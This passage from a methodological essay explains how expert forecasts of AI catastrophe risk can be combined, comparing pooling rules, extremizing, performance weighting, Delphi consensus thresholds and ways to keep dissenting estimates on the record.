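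The expected gap can shrink if the experts disagree about how the crux will resolve. Suppose the sceptic gives the test result a 5% chance, and would forecast 10.5% if it happened and 0.5% otherwise. The gap would become 24.5 points with the result and 13.1 without it. The expected gap is 16.5 points using the worried expert's probability of the result, and 13.6 using the sceptic's. A good shared crux is thus a question that both sides consider relevant and make different predictions about.

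The tournament had already suggested that such questions are scarce. Its most and least worried forecasters agreed surprisingly well on 45 short-run indicators, according to a passage from the tournament report quoted in a reply to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Forecasters who expect similar things over the next few years can't learn much from those years about which of them is right. The institute acknowledges that better cruxes may exist and has invited readers to look for them.

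### Trees of questions

Measuring cruxes one at a time ignores how they are connected. For instance, evidence that AI systems seek power is more likely if AI can already write and deploy other AI. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the collaboration never asked how the questions were correlated, so nobody knows how participants would respond to learning several answers at once.

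Its conditional trees project addresses this problem by using AI experts' forecasts to build a tree of conditional probabilities as informative as possible about AI risk. The researchers choose questions by value of information and put later questions on branches that depend on the answers to earlier ones.

We can extend the example of the expert's 20% into a small hypothetical tree. The next question after the test result is whether the major powers will sign a binding agreement on AI by 2035. The expert gives this a 40% chance if testers find the dangerous abilities and 10% if they don't.

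| Dangerous abilities by 2030 | Agreement by 2035 | Probability of this path | Chance of catastrophe on this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 12% | 20% |
| Yes | No | 18% | 45% |
| No | Yes | 7% | 5% |
| No | No | 63% | 14.5% |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives her original 20%. The tree also shows that an agreement is a much better crux if testers find the dangerous abilities than if they don't, which a list of single cruxes would not show. An agreement lowers her estimate by 25 points in the first case and by only 9.5 points in the second.

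Each yes-or-no question added to a tree doubles the number of paths through it, so researchers use the value of information to decide which few questions are worth an expert's time. This measures how much the answers would change the forecasts of the people asked, so a panel of sceptics and a panel of worried experts would probably produce different trees.

### What lasting disagreement can mean

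The two camps still disagreed after months of argument, and the participants clearly resisted the pull towards the group seen in conformity experiments. This might be a healthy sign that they think for themselves, but the independence was mostly between the camps. Many experts in the tournament had links to one movement, the organisers of the collaboration found its concerned members largely through personal recommendation, and the superforecasters know one another. The 22 people in these two camps therefore provide much less independent evidence than 22 strangers would.

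Entrenchment is a less comfortable explanation. It would account for the extreme long-run forecasts that Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues noticed, and for people taking their cue from their peers. But the concerned participants who lowered their estimates because governments had begun to act were responding to evidence against their position, so stubbornness is probably not the whole explanation. The two groups' incentives may also differ. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that people in AI safety have more to lose by being wrong, since if they are right they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%.

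Different starting assumptions can keep two people in disagreement even when both reason well. Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.1% and a worried expert at 25%, and they learn something that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Each should triple the odds. The sceptic goes from 1:999 to 3:999, or 0.3%, and the worried expert goes from 1:3 to 1:1, or 50%. They have responded to the evidence in the same way, but the gap between their probabilities has roughly doubled. To bring the sceptic to 25%, the evidence would have to be 333 times as likely if a catastrophe were coming as if it weren't. Few arguments are that strong, though a real demonstration might be.

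The assumptions are often about which outcome needs explaining. The risk is about 3% if a catastrophe requires five things to go wrong and each has a 50% chance, but about 67% if survival requires five things to go right and each has an 80% chance. Commenters on the institute's summary argued over this. One suggested that worried experts rely on long arguments because past experience counts against their view, so they have to explain why the future will differ. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade intelligent people with good track records is a strong sign that it is wrong too.

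That reply is reasonable, but it assumes that people who are good at forecasting the next year or two will also be good at forecasting unprecedented events, which is part of what the two sides dispute. The record so far also favours neither side. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Most of the collaboration's questions resolve in 2030. Even if one side then proves clearly better at predicting the decade, the institute considers it an open question how much that should increase confidence in that side's forecasts for 2100.

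## How averages and consensus rules treat minority and catastrophic estimates

Whoever commissions a study usually wants a single number, even when two camps still disagree after months of argument. An aggregation rule turns the many estimates into one. When the panel is divided, the choice of rule can change the result more than anything the experts learned from each other.

Suppose ten experts estimate the chance that AI causes a precisely defined catastrophe by 2050. Eight say 0.1% and two say 20%. Four common rules for combining these estimates give results that differ by up to a factor of 40.

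| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Halfway between the fifth and sixth answers in order, both 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Tenth root of the ten odds multiplied together, turned back into a probability | 0.30% |
| Trimmed mean | Mean after dropping the highest and lowest answers: (7 × 0.1% + 20%) / 8 | 2.6% |
| Mean | (8 × 0.1% + 2 × 20%) / 10 | 4.08% |

The second rule works with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't: *o* = *p* / (1 − *p*). For *n* experts, the pooled odds are

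*o* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

and the pooled probability is *o* / (1 + *o*). Here 0.1% is odds of 1:999 and 20% is odds of 1:4, so the pooled odds are (0.001001⁸ × 0.25²)^(1/10) = 0.00302, or about 0.30%.

The two dissenters affect the median only by being above the middle, so it would stay at 0.1% even if they both said 90%. It would also stay at 0.1% if two of the other eight changed their estimates to 20%, but a third change would raise it to 10.05% and a fourth to 20%.

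The mean weights the ten experts' estimates equally. The two dissenters contribute 4 of its 4.08 percentage points, so the mean would fall only to 4% if everyone in the majority had answered zero. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest estimates, which removes one dissenter and keeps the other. Trimming two estimates from each end would remove both dissenters and give 0.1%.

The geometric mean of odds compares estimates by the ratio of their odds. The dissenters' odds are about 250 times the majority's. Because the dissenters make up a fifth of the panel, they multiply the pooled odds by the fifth root of 250, or about 3. The rule is very sensitive to tiny estimates. If one of the eight in the majority said one in a billion, as one sceptic did in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the pooled probability would drop from 0.30% to 0.08%, while the arithmetic mean would only fall from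 4.08% to 4.07%. A single estimate of 0% makes the pooled probability zero, whatever the other nine panellists say.

### What would make each rule right

People defend the median because a few careless answers have little effect on it. If the two dissenters meant 0.20% but left out the decimal point, the mean should have been 0.12%, and the typing errors made it 34 times too high. The median is the same either way. But it would also be the same if the dissenters gave high estimates because they knew something the others didn't.

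*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives the conditions under which several rules produce exactly the right probability. Averaging is right when the estimates describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. Suppose eight experts estimate 0.1% using a model in which people can always switch AI systems off, and two estimate 20% using a model in which they can't. If the second model has a 20% chance of being correct, the overall probability is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 20% = 4.08%. This equals the plain mean of the ten estimates because two of the ten experts hold the second model. The plain mean therefore assumes that the share of experts who hold a model equals the chance that it is correct, but that share depends heavily on whom the organisers invited.

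The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for averaging probabilities, using the example of someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%. If exactly one expert is right and each is equally likely to be, 5.5% is correct.

If the experts instead hold separate pieces of evidence about the same case, the evidence should add up. Tammet and colleagues show that one should multiply the odds of two such experts and divide by the odds they both started from, so that the starting odds count only once. With ten experts, one divides by the starting odds nine times.

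If everyone on the example panel started from 0.1%, the eight have learned nothing and each dissenter has found evidence that multiplies the odds by 250. Combining the dissenters' evidence gives a 98% chance of catastrophe. If everyone started from 1%, each of the eight has found evidence that cuts the odds tenfold, and the combined probability is about 1 in 17 million.

Neither figure is believable for AI, because ten experts who have read the same papers don't have ten independent pieces of evidence. But the calculation shows that the ten answers leave out the experts' reasons. An expert might answer 0.1% after looking hard and finding good reasons for calm, or after seeing nothing to change their mind, and no formula that uses only the answers can distinguish the two.

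The theoretical case for the geometric mean of odds is weaker when a panel is split. According to Tammet and colleagues, it is exact when every expert reports the same evidence, or when two experts with separate evidence both double the logarithm of the odds that their evidence justifies. But experts who reason correctly from the same evidence and starting point would all give the same answer, and these ten experts gave different answers.

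The main argument for it is that it has worked well in practice. Ville Satopää and colleagues reported in 2014 that it beat the mean and the median on 69 geopolitical questions with about 1,300 forecasters. In an informal comparison on 847 resolved Metaculus questions, its average Brier score was 0.130, against 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean (lower is better).

These results provide little evidence about risks near 0.1%. The Metaculus comparison used probabilities from 1% to 99%, and the Brier score changes very little between one small probability and another. If the true chance is 4.08% and a panel reports 0.1%, its expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0016, a fifth of the gap between the scores of the mean and the geometric mean of odds on the Metaculus questions. The logarithmic score, which penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, would be a better test, but it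 would still need many resolved questions about rare events.

### Extremizing, and which way to push

Extremizing means pushing a pooled probability away from 50%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains why this is done using a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is initially equally likely. Two experts each see one flip come up heads, and each correctly puts the chance of heads on the next flip at two-thirds. If they saw the same flip, the right combined answer is also two-thirds. If they saw different flips, the coin has come up heads twice, and the right answer is three-quarters. An average gives two-thirds in both cases, so it is too close to 50% whenever the experts have different evidence.

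The usual correction, which is meant to account for experts' separate knowledge, raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. In the data that Satopää and colleagues used, the best power was between about 1.2 and 3.9. A power of 1.5 turns the example panel's 0.30% into 0.017%, or about 1 in 6,000, which is about a sixth of the panel's lowest estimate. A power of 2.5 gives about 1 in 2 million. Both results almost eliminate the influence of the two experts who may have had separate knowledge.

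The problem is using 50% as the neutral point. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. Pushing the forecast away from 50% would lower it, but it should rise, because the forecasters evidently have reasons to expect more rain than usual. The right neutral point is the base rate, the probability everyone would give without any special information. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) builds this base rate into the pooling formula and allows for anti-extremizing, or pulling a forecast back, when appropriate.

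There is no agreed base rate for AI catastrophe. If it is 0.1%, the panel's 0.30% is above it, and a power of 1.5 raises the result to 0.52%. If it is 1%, the same power lowers the result to 0.16%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, in its model of how forecasters share information, a small push away from 50% is more likely to help than to harm but is not guaranteed to help. That is a reasonable basis for extremizing hundreds of election forecasts, where gains and losses average out, but a poor one for extremizing a single forecast of a catastrophe. Even on ordinary questions the evidence is mixed, since a power of 2.5 made the geometric mean of odds slightly worse on the Metaculus questions.

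### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Researchers can give more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes how it scores each expert on "seed" questions, whose answers the researchers know and the experts don't.

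In the usual format, an expert gives three values for each quantity: one that she thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible answers into four bands. If she is well calibrated, then in 20 questions about one true value should fall below her lowest figure, nine in each of the middle bands and one above her highest figure. Her calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance:

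*C* = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2*q* Σ *s*ⱼ ln(*s*ⱼ / *p*ⱼ))

Here *q* is the number of questions, *s*ⱼ is the share of true values that fell in band *j*, *p*ⱼ is the share that should have, and χ²₃ is a standard statistical distribution for measuring such mismatches. The score falls very steeply:

| True values in each band, out of 20 | Misses by her 90% ranges | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 2 | 1 |
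| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6 | 0.10 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 0.00014 |

An information score then rewards narrow ranges, because an expert who always gives very wide ones can be well calibrated without telling anyone much. The expert's weight is her calibration score multiplied by her information score, and researchers can set it to zero if her calibration is too poor.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) summarises a comparison by Cooke and Louis Goossens in which the method beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. But they judged the results by the product of calibration and information, which also sets the method's weights, and this may have favoured the method. Other studies found that equal weights did about as well or only slightly worse.

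Performance weighting can give a minority view most of the weight or almost none. In a simulation with eight experts and 20 seed questions, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) found that the optimized version of the method put almost all the weight on one or two experts. With weights like these, the example panel's result could be close to 0.1% or close to 20%, depending on which experts did best on the seed questions.

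For AI catastrophes, the first difficulty is finding suitable seed questions. Skill at short-term AI questions may not carry over to a disaster in 2050, and questions about rare events would hardly separate good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose an expert gives 0.1% to each of 20 independent events. The chance that none of them happens is 98% if she is right, and still 82% if the true probability of each is 1%.

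Experts' errors on seed questions about AI would also tend to be correlated. If progress is unexpectedly fast one year, it can push test scores, revenue and computing power above most experts' ranges all at once. The classical score counts these as separate misses. In the 2026 simulation, this dependence led the method to penalise well-calibrated experts, especially those with the least information. An expert who gave honest, wide ranges could therefore lose influence because of one surprise.

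### The "surprisingly popular" answer

A different rule can select a minority answer without any test questions. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people to answer a question and predict how others would answer. The rule picks whichever answer is more common than people predicted.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be outnumbered, because they understand why others get it wrong. Both groups therefore predict a large majority for "yes". The actual majority is smaller, so the correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular.

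Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The art questions are the most relevant because expensive artworks are rare. Most people assume that an unfamiliar artwork is cheap, so majorities almost never recognise an expensive one. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to classify a work as expensive from 50% to about 25%.

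All ten experts in the example panel would say no if asked whether AI will cause a catastrophe, since even the dissenters think it unlikely. To apply the method, the organisers would have to ask something like whether the risk is above 5%, and two of the ten would then say yes. If the other eight predict that 10% of the panel will say yes and the two predict 30%, the average prediction is 14%. The actual share is 20%, which is higher than predicted, so the method selects "yes".

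But if the two dissenters predict that 70% will agree with them, the average prediction rises to 22% and "no" wins, although nobody has changed their view of AI. This could realistically happen, because the people most worried about AI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament overestimated how worried the others were. With only ten people, one odd prediction can decide the result. According to *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021), the mathematical guarantee that the rule finds the right answer applies to a crowd that grows without limit.

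Prelec and colleagues say that the rule can handle claims nobody can verify, such as historical disputes, and they suggest asking which answer current evidence favours. Researchers could use it on AI risk, but it is doubtful that it would work, because the theory assumes that people know roughly how the votes would split if each answer were true. People can imagine how many would call Philadelphia the capital if it really were, but nobody has seen how AI experts vote in a world heading for catastrophe and in one that isn't, so experts can't draw on that knowledge when they predict the vote.

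If every panellist has read a published survey of how AI researchers answered last year, their predictions of the panel's vote will be close to the actual vote, and the small difference that remains may be noise. The rule also works only if the minority has extra information. If the dissenters started from different assumptions instead, the surprising popularity of their answer would not show that it was right.

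### Consensus thresholds and contested items

Delphi researchers often use a consensus rule to decide which items to keep, which can remove an opinion more completely than any average. For example, the protocol for a German study, *Practice Areas, Skills, and Core Competencies of Advanced Practice Physiotherapists*, keeps an item if at least 70% of the panel rates it relevant and excludes it if 30% or fewer do. Panellists rate the remaining items again in the third round, and the researchers exclude any that still fall between the two thresholds.

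Suppose a panel of ten used this rule to decide which AI risks belong on a list for governments. A risk that two experts considered extremely important would have 20% agreement and be dropped after the first vote. A risk that split the panel five to five would be dropped after the last round. Readers of the final list couldn't tell either risk from one that nobody took seriously.

Excluding contested items may be sensible for a list of skills that physiotherapists need, where including one would commit people to something half of them reject. But disagreement about an item on a list of possible catastrophes is often a reason to examine it more closely.

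*A protocol for the development of core outcome sets for effectiveness trials*, which covers studies of kidney cancer, treats contested items differently. Researchers drop an item only if at least 70% of each group of participants rate it unimportant and at most 15% rate it very important. Items without agreement to keep or drop them are discussed at a meeting. If eight of ten experts rated an AI risk unimportant and two rated it very important, the risk would go to the meeting because 20% exceeds the 15% limit. The earlier consensus rule would overrule those two experts, although it doesn't use an average either.

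### When the dissenters leave

If the two dissenters drop out before the final round, all eight remaining answers are 0.1%, and so are their median, mean, trimmed mean and geometric mean of odds. The panel then appears unanimous, although its estimates had differed by a factor of 200, and no formula applied to the remaining answers can recover the missing ones.

Losing two people from a panel of ten would not be unusual. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing what clinical trials should measure, cites Delphi studies that lost between 0% and 17% of their participants, and the 272-expert study of AI risks lost about a fifth. If two of the ten left at random, the chance that they were the two dissenters would be 1 in 45. But dissenters may be more likely to leave than other members, because someone who has to justify herself every round may conclude that she is wasting her time.

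Michael Bardecki reported in 1984 that Delphi participants with extreme views were more likely to drop out than those close to the average. *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure*, a review of clinical studies, warns that people with minority opinions may be more likely to leave, so the final round can exaggerate agreement. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned* adds that researchers seldom openly report such changes in the panel.

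Organisers can check for the problem by comparing the first-round answers of people who left with those of people who stayed, as the kidney cancer protocol requires. In *Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data*, researchers also invite people to the second round even if they missed the first. For a probability, organisers could calculate the final result twice, once with only those who finished and once with the last known answer of everyone who took part. In the example, the means would be 0.1% and 4.08%, and readers could see from the difference that those who left had given higher estimates on average.

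### Errors that move each rule

There are good reasons not to keep every extreme answer. Extreme answers can be typing errors, and they make the mean depend heavily on who was invited. Inviting two more people from the dissenters' circle would have raised the mean to 6.7%, while inviting two more from the majority's would have lowered it to 3.4%. The median would be 0.1% in both cases.

People also find small probabilities hard to express. Many think in whole percentages, so an expert who believes 0.1% may write 1%. This error distorts the mean least, because the mean's accuracy depends mostly on the large answers, while that of the other two rules depends mostly on the small ones. If all eight members of the majority made this mistake, the mean would go from 4.08% to 4.8%, the geometric mean of odds from 0.30% to 1.9%, and the median from 0.1% to 1%.

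For an analyst worried about errors, checking the answers is therefore better than switching to the median. She can ask the two dissenters whether they meant 20%, and the other eight whether they can tell 0.1% from 1%. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest answers whether or not they are mistakes.

### When the rule changes a decision

Tammet and colleagues prove that, for two estimates, the mean, the geometric mean of odds and multiplied odds always fall on the same side of 50%, so someone who only wants to know whether an event is more likely than not can use any of them. But decisions about catastrophes usually depend on much lower thresholds.

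Suppose a safeguard costs *C* and would entirely prevent a catastrophe that would cost *L*. Without it, the expected loss is *pL*, so buying it pays when *p* is greater than *C* / *L*. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the four rules lead to these decisions:

| Cost of safeguard | Buy if risk is above | Median (0.1%) | Geometric mean of odds (0.30%) | Trimmed mean (2.6%) | Mean (4.08%) |
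|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 0.05% | Buy | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| $2 billion | 0.2% | Don't buy | Buy | Buy | Buy |
| $10 billion | 1% | Don't buy | Don't buy | Buy | Buy |
| $30 billion | 3% | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy | Buy |
| $50 billion | 5% | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |

The choice of formula can decide whether the government buys the safeguard if it costs between $1 billion and $40.8 billion, but makes no difference if it is very cheap or very expensive. Extremizing the geometric mean of odds with a power of 1.5, however, would rule out even the $0.5 billion safeguard, although all ten experts gave estimates high enough to justify it.

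If the eight are right, the expected loss is $1 billion, so buying the $10 billion safeguard wastes $9 billion. If the two are right, the expected loss is $200 billion, so not buying it costs $190 billion more than buying it. The safeguard is worth buying if the chance that the two are right is above 9 / (9 + 190), or about 4.5%.

The government therefore doesn't have to accept the 20% chance of the dissenters being right that is implied by using the mean. It could halve that figure because they may have answered carelessly, and halve it again because the organisers may have recruited too many worried people, and the purchase would still be justified at 5%.

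The same arithmetic can give too much power to a careless respondent. If the catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, the $10 billion safeguard is worth buying at any risk above 0.001%. If one person in a thousand says 20% without much thought and the other 999 say zero, the mean is still 0.02%, which is enough to justify the safeguard. With stakes that large, keeping every answer in the average is defensible only if someone has examined the reasons behind the highest ones.

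A single pooled number also doesn't show how much it would be worth to settle the dispute. If the dissenters do have a 20% chance of being right, buying the safeguard now costs $10 billion. If the government could first find out which camp was right, it would buy the safeguard only if the dissenters were, and otherwise accept an expected loss of $1 billion. Its expected cost would then be 0.2 × $10 billion + 0.8 × $1 billion = $2.8 billion, so finding out would be worth up to $7.2 billion. If all ten experts had said 4.08%, the mean and the decision to buy would be the same, but there would be no dispute between camps to resolve.

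## Methods that keep dissent on the record

Researchers can also publish a panel's disagreement as a finding. The best-known design for this is the policy Delphi, which Murray Turoff described in 1970. In his chapter of Linstone and Turoff's collection, he defines a policy issue as one that has no experts, only "informed advocates and referees". An engineer can estimate how far a ban on exporting AI chips would slow a rival country, but whether to impose the ban also depends on people's goals, which differ. The panel therefore sets out the options and the best case for and against each, and a decision-maker then chooses.

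### Wanting something and expecting it

Organisers of a policy Delphi state the issue, and panellists add options, vote on them and give reasons. The panel then rates the reasons and votes on the options again. The full sequence takes about five rounds. To save time, many organisers write the obvious options themselves and ask for reasons straight away, but then ideas that panellists add later get less scrutiny.

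Panellists rate each option separately for desirability and feasibility. Suppose two experts oppose a treaty to pause the training of the largest AI models. One thinks a pause would do harm, and the other would welcome it but thinks no country would comply. If asked only how much they support the treaty, both would rate it low, although only the second might change her mind if someone invented a good way to verify compliance. Panellists also rate each argument on how important it is and how much they trust it.

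Turoff's scales have four points and no neutral one, because he thought a neutral vote adds little to a policy debate. Panellists may still answer "no judgment". Between votes, the organisers point out the items that split the panel into opposed groups, those on which answers were evenly spread, and those that only a few people could judge, and ask for more comments on all of them.

Turoff noticed that people with strong views begin by assuming that a few facts will correct their opponents. They realise only in the third round that the other side also has a case, and then start to argue carefully. A panel may begin in agreement and end in disagreement because the issue turned out to be harder than it looked. This would count as a failure in an ordinary Delphi, but it can be a useful result in Turoff's Policy Delphi.

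Many researchers still look for agreement when they use the policy Delphi method. Vicente Oliva (2026), in *The art in policy Delphi practice*, reviewed 164 studies and found no settled threshold for agreement; proposals ranged from 51% to 80%. She argues that unspoken ideas about which views are credible often bias the results towards consensus.

### The European study

Ojanen and colleagues believe their study, published in December 2025, is the first policy Delphi on the governance of AI itself. They drew its topics from background research and tested them with experts at a meeting in Brussels. Their first questionnaire, in April 2024, was meant to identify the issues experts disagreed on most, including the risks of AI, gaps in European rules and the role of citizens. They invited 203 people, and 22 replied. The second questionnaire, which asked about specific policies, had 19 respondents,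 12 of whom had also answered the first. Only three of the 29 participants worked in industry.

The table shows average ratings for some of the statements, from 1 (very unlikely or very undesirable) to 5 (very likely or very desirable).

| Statement | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| AI will develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 4.18 | 1.67 |
| Safety concerns will lead to severe limits on larger models in the next few years | 2.68 | 3.33 |
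| Robust global governance of AI will exist by the end of the decade | 2.91 | 4.38 |
| The EU will set up citizen panels or similar bodies on AI | 2.82 | 4.14 |

Respondents strongly favoured global governance and citizen panels but doubted that either would happen. Ojanen and colleagues call this a desirability–probability gap, and a questionnaire with one rating per item would not have shown it.

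Their consensus labels are less informative, because a "neutral" answer could count as agreement with the answer next to it. On limits to larger models, 41% of respondents thought such limits unlikely and 41% were neutral, and the researchers recorded this as high consensus. They report more consensus, "or at least neutrality", than they had expected. Some of that consensus probably comes from the scale, which offered the neutral midpoint that Turoff had left out.

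The researchers say opinions were divided in particular on whether companies would follow European rules worldwide and on whether international cooperation should focus on the safety of the most advanced systems. The spread of the answers suggests two different kinds of division. On European rules, the average was 3.16 with a standard deviation of only 0.83, so many respondents were close to neutral. On advanced systems, the standard deviation was 1.29. It was higher still, at 1.57, for the importance of a new scientific body such as a "CERN for AI". An even spread of the 19 respondents over the five points would have given a standard deviation of about 1.45, so opinions on the new body must have clustered towards the two ends.

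The ratings did not reveal one important split, which was over the kind of risk respondents had in mind. When asked how large the risks from AI would be over the next two decades, respondents gave an average rating of 3.95, with a standard deviation of 0.65, which looks like agreement. But in their comments, some worried about harm to society in the near and medium term and others about long-term threats to human existence. Two people who both answered 4 could have been rating very different risks, such as biased hiring software and human extinction.

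Ojanen and colleagues conclude that the policy Delphi suits a fast-moving and uncertain subject, and that the comments were especially valuable on the most controversial questions. The split over risk supports the second conclusion. The study is weaker evidence for the rest of the method, because the panel never saw the first round's results in full and nobody voted twice on the same item. So it can't show whether exchanging arguments made the disagreements clearer.

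### Telling two camps from general uncertainty

Suppose two panels of 20 experts rate how likely AI is to kill more than a million people by 2050.

| Rating | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very unlikely) | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 (very likely) | 4 | 0 |

Both panels have a median of 3, a mean of 3 and an interquartile range of 2 to 4, so standard Delphi feedback would be identical for both. The standard deviation is misleading here because it is lower for panel B (1) than for panel A (1.41), which makes panel B look closer to agreement. Panel A has no common view, while panel B is split between two views, and none of its members answered 3.

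A histogram, which shows how many people gave each answer, makes the difference obvious and takes almost no effort to publish. For probabilities, the bars should cover equal ratios, such as 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10%. On an ordinary scale from 0 to 100%, an expert at 0.1% and one at 4% would probably fall in the same bar.

Statistical tests can check whether two peaks are more than an impression. A simple measure is the bimodality coefficient:

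*b* = (*s*² + 1) / *k*

Here *s* is skewness, which measures how lopsided the answers are, and *k* is kurtosis, which measures how much the extreme answers contribute to the spread. An even spread over a continuous scale gives 0.56, and higher values suggest two peaks. Panel A scores 0.59 and panel B scores 1, the maximum. But a panel in which 19 people answer 2 and one answers 5 also scores 1, so the same score can come from a large camp or a lone dissenter. People's preference for round numbers, such as 5% and 10%, may also show up in a test as separate camps.

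Researchers can also compare groups defined in advance. Turoff's chapter describes a measure that adds up the differences in average vote between every pair of groups. Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys*, used the Mann–Whitney test, which in effect pairs every member of one group with every member of another and counts how often the first gives the higher answer. They recommend at least 15 to 20 people per group, but the largest group in either round of the European study had eight. Such comparisons also miss any camp whose members are spread across the groups. If half the academics and half the officials in panel B belonged to each camp, the two professions would have the same average.

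Cluster analysis avoids this problem by grouping people according to their answers to several questions. Four invented experts show how it works:

| | AI surpasses people by 2040 | Developers lose control of it | Governments react in time | Catastrophe by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Expert 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Expert 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |

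The distance between two experts is the sum of the differences between their rows. Experts 1 and 2 are 2 points apart and belong in the same group. Experts 3 and 4 gave the same answer about catastrophe but are 8 points apart, because expert 3 expects slow progress and expert 4 expects governments to cope. Expert 3 is closer to expert 1, at 5 points. If AI progressed faster than expert 3 expects, she would have good reason to join the worried group, but expert 4 would not.

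*Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research* describes lasting dissent as "clustered consensus", meaning that most experts belong to one of a few groups that agree internally. It warns that pressing such a panel further can create an artificial consensus. Researchers can also mistakenly find groups where none exist, because many clustering programs will divide any data into groups, even random answers. They should check that the same groups appear when they leave out a question or a few people.

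If the groups prove robust, the final report can give each one its own scenario, along with the number of experts in the group, the range of their estimates and the evidence that would change their minds. Researchers should write each scenario from the experts' comments and let members of the group correct it, since people with similar ratings may have different reasons. Kattirtzi and Winskel's *Continuity and Disruption in UK Energy System Change* also mapped disagreement among experts, in this case about the future of British energy.

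### Belief and Plausibility

A single expert's probability can also hide something, namely how much of it rests on evidence. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking for more than one number. An expert divides 100% between the support she sees for a catastrophe (*C*), the support for no catastrophe (*N*) and a remainder that she can't commit to either (*I*). Two measures follow:

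Belief = *C*

Plausibility = 1 − *N* = *C* + *I*

Lohn explains Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief that it will land on a star is one in six, because you know of only one star. The Plausibility is four in six, because the three unseen sides may all have stars. If you guess the unseen sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is one in three.

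If an expert commits 5% to catastrophe, 55% to no catastrophe and 40% to neither, her Belief in catastrophe is 5% and her Plausibility is 45% (5% + 40%). Lohn calculates her probability of catastrophe as 5 / (5 + 55), or 8.3%, which ignores the uncommitted 40%. Dividing that 40% equally between the two outcomes would give 25% instead, so her probability depends on how the uncommitted share is treated.

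The measures can distinguish between experts who give the same probability. An expert who commits 25% to catastrophe and 75% against it has a probability of 25%, as does one who commits 0.1% to catastrophe and 0.3% against it and leaves 99.6% open. The first claims to know a great deal and the second almost nothing. Lohn also shows that the sceptics and worried experts in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, whose probabilities were 0.1% and 25%, could in theory have had the same Belief of 0.05%. They would then have disagreed only about the case against catastrophe and how much is unknown. Given the arguments each side made, he doubts they had the same Belief, but nobody asked them whether they did.

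Whether a range from 5% to 45% gives a decision-maker enough guidance depends on the decision. If a safeguard is worth its cost at any risk above 2%, both ends of the range favour buying it. If it is worth its cost only above 60%, neither end does. If the threshold is 10%, the Belief of 5% is too low to justify buying it, but the Plausibility of 45% is high enough. Always acting on Plausibility would not work well, because a danger that nobody has studied has a Plausibility of 100%. For a decision that can't wait, a single probability is therefore more useful, even a poor one. The range is more helpful for deciding whether to pay for research first, since new evidence might reduce the uncommitted 40%.

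Combining experts is harder still. Suppose one is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain, and each has separate evidence. Lohn works out what happens under different assumptions about the rest of their certainty:

| Treatment of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommitted | Either rule | 32% | 100% |
| Certain of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
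| Certain of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Dempster's rule discards the conflicting part of the evidence and rescales the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which can make disagreement between experts look like shared uncertainty. If one expert is certain of catastrophe and another is certain there will be none, Yager's rule gives a Belief of zero and a Plausibility of 100%, the same result as if neither knew anything. Dempster's rule gives no answer in this case, because it has to divide by zero. To preserve dissent, a study should therefore publish each expert's three numbers.

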